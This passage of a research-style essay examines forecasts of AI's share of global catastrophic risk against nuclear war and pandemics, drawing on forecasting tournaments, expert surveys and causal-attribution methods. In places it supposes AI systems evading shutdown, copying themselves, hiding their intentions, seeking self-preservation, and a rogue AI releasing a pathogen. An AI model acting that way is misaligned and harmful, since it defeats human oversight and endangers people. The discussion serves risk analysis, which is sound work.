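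There are serious grounds for doubting predictions of nuclear war's environmental effects. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment by the National Academies that Congress requested, found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage between the war and its effects on the environment. It found relatively large uncertainty about how cities would burn and how much soot the fires would release, and about how people and economies would respond. Errors also accumulate from one stage to the next. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. Some XPT participants suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control might be drawn to frightening models, but admitted that frightening models might equally have led those researchers to campaign.

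Even moderate doubts at each stage can greatly lower the estimate of nuclear risk. Superforecasters gave a 3.7% chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people by 2100. Suppose such a war has a 70% chance of burning many cities, the fires then have a 60% chance of sending up enough soot, and governments then have a 50% chance of failing to feed a tenth of humanity. The product is 0.8%, well below the superforecasters' estimate for AI. With 90% at each step, it would be 2.7%, slightly above the AI estimate.

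Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that the likelihood and consequences of nuclear war are both highly uncertain. He still considers it clearly a global catastrophic risk, but thinks it is wrong to call it an existential one. If that is right, nuclear war is an alternative to AI as the cause of a global catastrophe, but hardly one as the cause of extinction.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

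The XPT collected forecasts for pandemics at two levels of severity. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports these medians for 2100.

| A pathogen kills, within five years | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people, natural pathogen | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| More than 10% of people, natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| More than 1% of people, engineered pathogen | 4% | 10.25% |
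| More than 10% of people, engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |

The figures for 10% come from a survey after the tournament that only seven biorisk experts completed, but the ratio between the 1% and 10% figures is still informative. Under Steinhardt's rule, a pandemic ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare. The experts' answers for natural pathogens fit this almost exactly. The superforecasters thought more than a quarter of the natural pandemics that kill 1% of people would go on to kill 10%, which seems high compared with the historical record.

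Most teams put the historical rate of pandemics that kill 1% of humanity at about 0.3% a year, or 20–24% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 3.63% is roughly a sixth of that. They mostly attributed the lower risk to vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, happened when an old disease reached people who had never been exposed to it. Few such populations remain, so a comparable pandemic would now require a pathogen that is new to everyone. However, air travel, aging populations and changes in land use raise the risk.

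Past epidemics provide almost no guide to engineered pathogens. A natural pathogen gains nothing by killing its host, but a person designing one might intend it to kill. Several XPT forecasters expected dangerous pathogens to be easier to create than to defend against. Others questioned why anyone would use one, since a government can't aim a pandemic at its enemies and already has weapons that it can. This objection applies less to a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

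The biorisk experts' answers about bioweapons are hard to reconcile with their 3% forecast. They expected between three and four attacks by 2050 that kill more than 1,000 people, but their median for attacks that kill more than 100,000 was zero. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two sets of answers, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If they were counting pathogens released by AI, AI would be the cause of part of the biological risk in these forecasts.

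More recent studies use thresholds too low to help estimate the risk of a global catastrophe. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year is for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that lone attackers currently have a 0.15% chance a year of starting an epidemic, which AI's help could raise to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million per epidemic, and a global catastrophe requires nearly 600 times as many. Steinhardt's rule can't be used to extrapolate that far, because it fails even for events that kill less than 1% of people. Both studies suggest that AI may be raising the risk from pathogens, in which case AI's share depends partly on whether an epidemic started with AI's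 help counts as caused by AI.

According to Williams, every group of participants in the XPT considered pathogens the least likely of the three man-made causes, behind AI and nuclear weapons. But pathogens still add to the combined probability of the causes other than AI. Specialists in each field put the risk at 12% for AI, 8% for nuclear weapons and 3.85% for pathogens. Nuclear weapons and pathogens together come to 11.85%, so AI's share of the total is almost exactly half. Specialists may all overestimate the danger they study, but if they do so by the same factor, AI's share stays the same.

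### The difficulty of killing 800 million people

The superforecasters who thought AI was the smaller danger also had doubts about how it would kill so many people. Hadshar quotes the arguments their teams wrote in 2022. Many of these arguments are about extinction, and they give much less reason to doubt that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

The clearest example is the argument that remote populations would survive, which applies to extinction more than to catastrophe. One team pointed out that 2 million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, while extinction in the XPT meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Another compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. These are good reasons to expect some survivors. But the people in the Sahara make up only 0.025% of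 humanity, and an attacker could pass the 10% threshold for a catastrophe by killing only people in large cities. Dispersal also protects people from nuclear war and disease, so it doesn't clearly make either a more likely cause of extinction than AI.

Some forecasters also applied the logistics argument to the 10% threshold. Killing hundreds of millions of people one group at a time would take an enormous army. Nuclear winter and pandemics avoid this problem because the harm spreads without further effort. An AI could do the same only by causing one of these or inventing something similar. One team doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design and release a pathogen that kills 10% of humanity, because it would take a lot of laboratory work and perhaps the cooperation of its intended victims. If the team is right, this difficulty lowers the risk from human bioterrorists at least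 as much as the risk from AI.

A stronger argument for the other causes is that people could fight back against an AI. An AI would need chips, mines and robot factories to act without people's help. One team argued that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries would try to destroy these while the AI was trying to gain control of them. People have no similar defense against a nuclear winter, because armed forces can't attack the soot that causes it. But the argument depends on people noticing the threat in time and agreeing on a response. An AI that hid its intentions or worked through human allies might give them little warning.

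Teams with low forecasts also expected institutions to keep AI away from anything that could kill on this scale. They saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, since doing so would add risk without any military benefit, and they expected a human to remain involved in decisions about those weapons. Other teams replied that armed forces do have a reason to use AI, because they want to respond faster to a suspected attack, and that companies and governments would hand over other important systems because AI runs them more efficiently. These teams argued that one careless organization might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

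This disagreement is about how people will behave, so a forecaster's trust in institutions affects estimates of the risk from AI and from other causes. Someone who trusts governments to keep control of AI may also trust them to avoid nuclear war, which lowers both estimates and can leave AI's share of the total risk unchanged. To conclude that another cause is more likely, a forecaster needs a reason to think that institutions will handle AI better than they handle nuclear weapons and pathogens. The record since 1945 gives some reason for confidence about nuclear weapons, but there is no comparable record for AI.

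## What studies of the disagreement found

Trust in institutions is only one difference between people who fear AI most and people who fear something else more. Researchers have looked for others by having the two sides argue with each other, surveying AI experts and analyzing public debates. These studies measured beliefs about AI risk, not AI's share of the total risk, so they can help explain differences in the share only with some assumption about how people see the other dangers.

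### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were worried about AI and were a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The other 11 were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT.

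Each participant estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median estimate started at 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the skeptical group. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

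Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to pay attention.

The two sides disagreed despite considerable effort. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. In a final survey, both groups listed their opponents' best arguments much as the opponents themselves did.

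Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is. The XPT's medians for extinction from AI were much closer together, at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

### What a shared crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. The organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that people could check by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

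The best shared crux was whether METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would reduce the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair was Blake and Yael, both aliases.

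| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | – |

The gap grows if the answer is yes and shrinks if it is no, so the expected change depends on how likely each answer is. Blake and Yael disagree about that too. The calculation therefore combines their two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 15/85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 31.5/68.5 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

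0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The best shared crux would narrow the original 22.7-point gap by 1.0 point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a remaining gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. Their figures probably differ because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied the resulting percentage to the 22.7 points. Either way, the crux would close about 5% of the gap.

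Nearly all of the expected reduction in the gap comes from Yael becoming less worried. Yael's estimate is now 22.9%, and it would rise to 30.5% after a yes or fall to 19.4% after a no. Yael gives a yes a 31.5% chance, which makes the average of those two outcomes 22.9%, so Yael expects no change on average. The combined probability of a yes is only 22.2%. At that probability, a no is more likely than Yael thinks, so Yael's estimate is expected to fall and the gap to shrink.

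The skeptics' low starting estimates also limit how far the answer to any question could be expected to raise them. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one, but the project didn't collect forecasts for combinations.

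Many popular topics in the AI debate were not cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would change the median forecast on either side. The question that would change each side's forecast most was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For the skeptics, this was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The researchers' opinions wouldn't change the median skeptic's forecast.

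In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better cruxes by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked which events would substantially change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Questions scored well if their answers were likely to change the estimate a lot, so a question about an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen scored badly.

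Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best question in the comparison asked whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffectual. Its answer would give a superforecaster only about 6% of the information they would get from knowing whether AI causes extinction. Like the adversarial collaboration, this result suggests that no single event is likely to settle the dispute.

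The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts also considered harm, but gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether researchers had managed to align advanced AI with human goals. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their experts were all highly concerned and their superforecasters relatively skeptical. The difference between the groups could therefore come from their professions or from how worried they already were.

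### Where the two groups parted

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI will be far more capable than people, how often it will acquire dangerous goals, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop AI with these thinking abilities by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned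 group.

The disagreement about goals was probably even more important. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give an advanced AI a reason to gather resources and remove people who might interfere. The skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely. One of them put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high.

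Forecasts for different routes to extinction by 2100 give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is about whether AI will have dangerous goals. For extinction that an AI causes on purpose, the two groups' medians were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of 600. For extinction that people cause on purpose with AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. Both routes require very capable AI and a way to kill everyone, but the groups disagreed much less about the second, which doesn't require the AI itself to have a dangerous goal.

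The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill the last survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%. The concerned group's estimate was 32 times the skeptics', whereas their final estimates for an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of almost 170. Doubts that AI could kill people in remote places explain a good part of that larger gap, but the groups still disagreed widely about a disaster that could leave three billion people alive.

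The skeptics expected early accidents to lead to strong safeguards, while the concerned group expected competition to make AI companies careless. Concerned participants mostly predicted that particular policies wouldn't change their forecasts much. Yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started to take the risk seriously. People may not be very good at predicting what will change their minds, which is a reason to be cautious about all the crux results.

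These disagreements reflected different starting points, and neither side could refute the other with a fact about AI. One concerned participant described the skeptics as listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiplying their probabilities to get a small number. The concerned group instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and got a small probability for that. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group distrusted historical comparisons for a technology without precedent.

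Public debates show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared the reasoning behind more than 9,000 pairs of opposing conclusions. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample, but they were making a case in public rather than forecasting, so the agreement with the adversarial collaboration is useful extra evidence.

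### A longer horizon and more kinds of harm

The two groups came much closer to agreeing when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted more kinds of harm from AI. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
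| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% because medians of separate answers needn't match the median total.)

The concerned group placed nearly all of the danger in this century, while the skeptics spread it over many centuries. The groups were also closer on the wider list of harms. Their medians for these harms before 2100 differed by a factor of less than five, compared with more than 100 for an existential catastrophe alone. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people will misuse AI in a way that makes life much worse by 2100. Many skeptics didn't consider their own forecasts reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

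A longer horizon wouldn't necessarily raise AI's share of catastrophic risk, because other risks accumulate too. If non-AI risk stayed at the XPT superforecasters' rate of about 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one non-AI catastrophe would reach 63% over a thousand years. Two people could therefore agree that AI will probably do great harm eventually and still disagree about whether another kind of catastrophe will happen first.

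### How much timelines explain

If skeptics are less worried mainly because they expect advanced AI later, asking everyone to assume the same arrival date should bring their estimates closer together. The XPT's follow-up survey, reported by Hadshar, tested this with two assumptions, and the adversarial collaboration tested it with one. The table compares the median estimates for 2100, which are for extinction in the XPT and for existential catastrophe in the collaboration.

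| Study and assumption | Superforecasters or skeptics | AI experts or concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| XPT, general AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| XPT, world economy grows over 15% in one year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Collaboration, no assumption | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
| Collaboration, same growth by 2070 | 0.5% | 26% | 52 |

The ratios fall in each case but stay well above 1, so timelines do not fully explain the disagreement. In percentage points, the XPT gap widens from about 2 to 5 when everyone assumes general AI.

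The growth assumption is an imperfect substitute for a date, because the collaboration's 22 participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

The XPT's results probably overstate the effect of timelines, because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, with no assumption about AI, were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as the answers that assumed general AI. Some of the increase is probably real, though, because the people who answered the follow-up gave somewhat lower AI risks than the whole tournament did, so their totals may have been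 lower too.

There is also a limit on how much the assumption can raise a consistent forecaster's estimate:

P(AI extinction) ≥ P(general AI by 2070) × P(AI extinction | general AI by 2070)

A person who gives general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070 can at most double their estimate of AI risk by assuming that it does. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, so a typical member of either group gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Yet in the follow-up, the superforecasters' answer more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. The follow-up may have used a more demanding definition of general AI, but the switch to extinction from any cause probably explains part of the increase.

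Since then, the difference in timelines has disappeared. In LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists considered AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. (This doesn't mean an even chance by 2050. Half of 80% is only 40%.)

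The superforecasters had also raised their expectations more than the experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

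If the superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk in 2022 mainly because they expected advanced AI to arrive late, their estimates should since have moved close to the experts'. In LEAP's next wave, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to a much smaller AI disaster, but that is weak evidence of how their estimates would compare for a catastrophe that killed 800 million people.

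One person's estimate of AI's share can still depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to progress, as the answers to LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios suggest. But two people who expect the same speed can disagree about what a very capable AI would do.

### Tools, agents and familiarity

AI experts also disagree among themselves about what a very capable AI would do. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

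The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

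| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

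Most people in the survey (77%) agreed with the last statement. The groups differed most on whether people overstate the risks and whether humans can always turn AI off. The second question is close to the one about goals that divided participants in the adversarial collaboration, since an AI without goals of its own has no reason to resist being turned off.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with such concepts. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the correlation doesn't show that reading makes people worry. The adversarial collaboration suggests that any effect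 of reading is small, at least for experienced forecasters. Its skeptics read the main arguments, questioned specialists and could explain instrumental convergence, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from one fellowship program. The survey is therefore better evidence that the two clusters exist than of how many experts belong to each.

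### General pessimism

Beliefs about AI can't explain all of the disagreement, because people who worry about AI also tend to worry about unrelated dangers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares XPT participants' answers about AI with their answers about natural disasters such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar flares. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%.

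A link between AI and engineered pandemics would make sense, since AI might help people create pathogens, but AI doesn't make asteroid impacts more likely. Clancy therefore thinks that either experts are biased toward pessimism or superforecasters are biased toward optimism, and considers the first more likely. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may be drawn to studying them, while superforecasters regularly find out when they have been too optimistic.

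The correlation doesn't by itself show that the experts are the biased group, because it compares people who are more and less worried about AI, not experts and superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters had almost the same median estimate for extinction from natural causes. Part of the pattern could also come from how people use small numbers. Some may write 0.1% to mean practically zero, while others would write 0.01% or less.

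General pessimism affects AI risk much more than it affects AI's share, because raising every risk by the same factor leaves the share unchanged. Suppose one forecaster puts the AI risk at 2% and the non-AI risk at 6%, so AI's share is 25%. A second forecaster triples both numbers out of general pessimism, then doubles the AI risk because of a specific worry about AI. This gives 12% and 18%, so AI's share is 40%. The second forecaster's AI risk is six times the first's, but the odds that AI is the cause only double, from 1:3 to 2:3.

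Two of the four disagreements in the adversarial collaboration, about when AI will surpass people and what goals it will have, mostly affect estimates of AI risk and so change AI's share. The other two, about whether remote communities would survive and whether governments would respond well, also affect estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, so their effect on AI's share can cancel out.

The two groups would probably still disagree about AI's share of the risk. The concerned group's estimate of the probability that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity was 32 times the skeptics'. For both groups to give AI the same share, the concerned group's estimate for a non-AI disaster of that size would also have to be 32 times the skeptics'. Suppose the skeptics put the non-AI risk at 1%, which would make their share for AI 50%. If the concerned group agreed on the 1%, their share for AI would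 be 97%. If their estimate for non-AI disasters was instead 14 times the skeptics', the same factor by which Clancy's most worried third was more pessimistic about natural disasters, their share for AI would still be 70%.

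## What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

Two people could expect the same catastrophes this century and still disagree about AI's share, because they might disagree about which ones AI caused. For example, LEAP's experts disagreed about how closely AI is connected to the other dangers, but both sides could be expecting the same AI-assisted war. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the risks from several dangers, one forecaster was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count" under AI.

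### Three test cases

Suppose that each of these events kills more than a tenth of humanity within a year.

- The designed pathogen: an extremist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen and then releases it. The group couldn't have done this without the model's help.
- The false alarm: an AI early-warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening. A government believes the report and launches nuclear weapons.
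- The rogue release: an AI system acting on its own, against its makers' wishes, obtains a pathogen and releases it.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (O'Prey and Teran) describes an exercise similar to the designed pathogen example. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, senior leaders had to respond to a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI.

Each case involves AI and a weapon that people feared long before AI, so a forecaster could count it as an AI catastrophe, a biological or nuclear one, or both.

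### The rules in use

The Metaculus question about AI's share covers an AI "failure-mode" and requires the catastrophe to result "principally" from the deployment of AI. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a Metaculus question by the user lbiii (2024), has a much broader rule, which counts events that would have been impossible or extremely unlikely "but for" substantial involvement of AI in the year before.

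The XPT question, as Hadshar reports it, was whether AI "will cause" the disaster. The LEAP question was about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". For its forecasts by AI models, the Forecasting Research Institute required AI to be the "proximate cause".

Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, has markets with very different rules for what counts as caused by AI. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes human decisions in which AI is only a tool, such as war. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths* requires that the incident result directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and that it wouldn't have happened without AI. Helping a person develop a weapon isn't enough. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* includes "use or misuse" of AI, and resolves based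 on whether an official body or a major news organization blames AI.

The table shows how each rule classifies the three cases, ignoring the different death tolls that the questions require. "Both" means the case counts as an AI catastrophe but could equally count as a biological or nuclear one under the same rule.

| Rule | Designed pathogen | False alarm | Rogue release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI's share: "principally" from AI | Probably another cause | Unclear | AI |
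| lbiii, extinction: "but for" AI | Both | Both | Both |
| XPT, in Hadshar: AI "will cause" it | Unclear, perhaps both | Unclear, perhaps both | Both |
| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute: "directly caused" | Probably another cause | Unclear | AI |
| AI models' forecasts, Forecasting Research Institute: "proximate cause" | Probably another cause | Unclear | AI |
| Manifold, rogue AI: no human decisions with AI as a tool | Another cause | Another cause | AI |
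| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths: direct result of AI's output | Another cause | Probably AI | AI |
| Manifold, blame: "use or misuse" | AI | AI | AI |

The rogue release counts as caused by AI under every rule except possibly the one used by Manifold's market on rogue AI, which excludes incidents in which the operators knew about the risk and ignored it. Taken literally, that might exclude a release by a system from a company whose own staff had publicly warned of the risk.

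The rules differ most on the designed pathogen. The AI did what its users wanted, so "failure-mode" seems the wrong description, and most people would call the extremists the principal cause. Under lbiii's rule, the attack counts as caused by AI only if the AI was involved within the last year. If the group stored the pathogen for eighteen months after the AI helped design it, the same attack might not count.

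The false alarm is the hardest case to classify. The AI clearly failed, but people decided to launch, and nuclear weapons killed the victims. In law, a "proximate cause" is one close enough to the harm to hold someone responsible for it. Courts often decide that an earlier act is not the proximate cause if another person then deliberately commits a crime, which would exclude the designed pathogen from the catastrophes caused by AI. A launch after a false alarm is different, because warning systems are built to make people react.

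Forecasters may also read a rule more broadly than its wording suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how AI might cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They named transport accidents and people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. If they interpreted "directly caused by AI" in the same way, their 5% estimate for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 partly covers wars and attacks that people start.

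### But-for causes and the probability of causation

A *but-for cause* of an event is something without which the event wouldn't have happened. AI is a but-for cause in all three test cases, but so are the extremists, the government's decision to launch and the existence of nuclear weapons. Every event has countless but-for causes, including the births of the people involved. Most rules therefore add a word such as "principally" or "directly", or a time limit.

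Using AI in an attack doesn't automatically make AI a but-for cause. If the extremists could easily have hired a biologist to do the same work, the attack would have happened anyway. A comparison with a world without AI also needs to hold the rest of the case fixed. Any global catastrophe is extremely unlikely in a given year, so lbiii's "extremely unlikely" would cover almost every case if we ignored that a group of extremists was already trying to cause one.

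Usually nobody can be certain what would have happened without AI. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl study several ways to express this uncertainty. The most useful one here is the *probability of necessity*:

PN = P(the catastrophe would not have happened without AI | AI was involved and the catastrophe happened)

Suppose the risk is r₁ with AI and r₀ without it, that the difference between them is due only to AI, and that AI never prevents a catastrophe. Then

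PN = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk includes estimates that fit this formula. The study's median expert estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain milestones, such as matching a team of leading virologists on a test of practical knowledge. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

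Out of 1,000 years, that means 3 with an epidemic at baseline and 15 with the more capable AI. So 12 of the 15 epidemics wouldn't have happened without it:

PN = (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%

With the safeguards, the AI causes only 1 epidemic in 4, so the probability of necessity is 25%. An investigator who knows only that an epidemic happened in a world with such AI should be much less ready to blame AI if the safeguards were in place.

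The 80% is a minimum if AI also prevents some epidemics. Suppose better surveillance using AI stops one of the 3 baseline epidemics. Only 2 of the 15 would then have happened anyway, so AI caused 13, or 87%. Tian and Pearl show that without the assumption that AI never prevents anything, the risks with and without AI give only a range for the probability of necessity, which here is 80% to 100%.

A comparison of the total risk by 2100 with and without AI can miss some of the catastrophes AI helped to cause. Suppose AI helps a group to cause a catastrophe in 2040 that the group would have caused alone in 2060. AI contributed to the catastrophe, but there would have been one by 2100 without it. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described the same problem for diseases in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). An exposure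 can contribute to a case by making it happen earlier, and a count of the extra cases by some later date misses that contribution.

### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

In epidemiology, an *attributable fraction* is the proportion of cases that would not have happened without a particular cause. The attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a case that needed two causes counts toward both.

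In a hypothetical example, ten centuries each have exactly one catastrophe. In three of them AI acts alone, in three others human attackers act without AI, and in the remaining four human attackers succeed only because AI helps them.

- Without AI, 7 of the 10 catastrophes would not have happened, so AI's attributable fraction is 70%.
- Without the attackers, 7 of the 10 would not have happened either, so theirs is also 70%.

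The fractions add up to 140%, although each century has only one catastrophe, because some catastrophes count toward both fractions. (The total can also exceed 100% for a different reason, when two separate catastrophes happen in one century.) Both fractions are correct. Preventing AI from helping or acting would avoid seven catastrophes, and so would stopping the attackers, but doing both would avoid fewer than fourteen.

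Attributable fractions can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose an AI system's false alarm and a radar operator's mistaken report arrive together, and either alone would have been enough to start a nuclear war. The war would still have happened if only one of them had occurred, so neither is a but-for cause.

Making the shares add up to 100% requires choosing how to divide the four joint catastrophes. AI's share is 70% if they all count as AI, 30% if they all count as human attacks, and 50% if each is split equally. The equal split has some mathematical support. Removing AI first prevents seven catastrophes, and then removing the attackers prevents the other three. The opposite order gives the attackers seven and AI three, so the average over the two orders is five each. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

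The facts about the ten centuries are the same under all three rules, so a single share for AI has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to divide joint causes.

Published forecasts make it hard to tell how people classified catastrophes with more than one cause. The XPT asked about the total risk separately, as Hadshar notes, so a participant could count an AI-started nuclear war under both AI and nuclear weapons without raising the total. If many did, the estimates for individual causes would tend to add up to more than the total. The superforecasters' estimates add up to less. The specialists' estimates add up to more than the experts' total, but these figures come from different groups of people, which could easily produce such a gap.

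### How far the rule can move the answer
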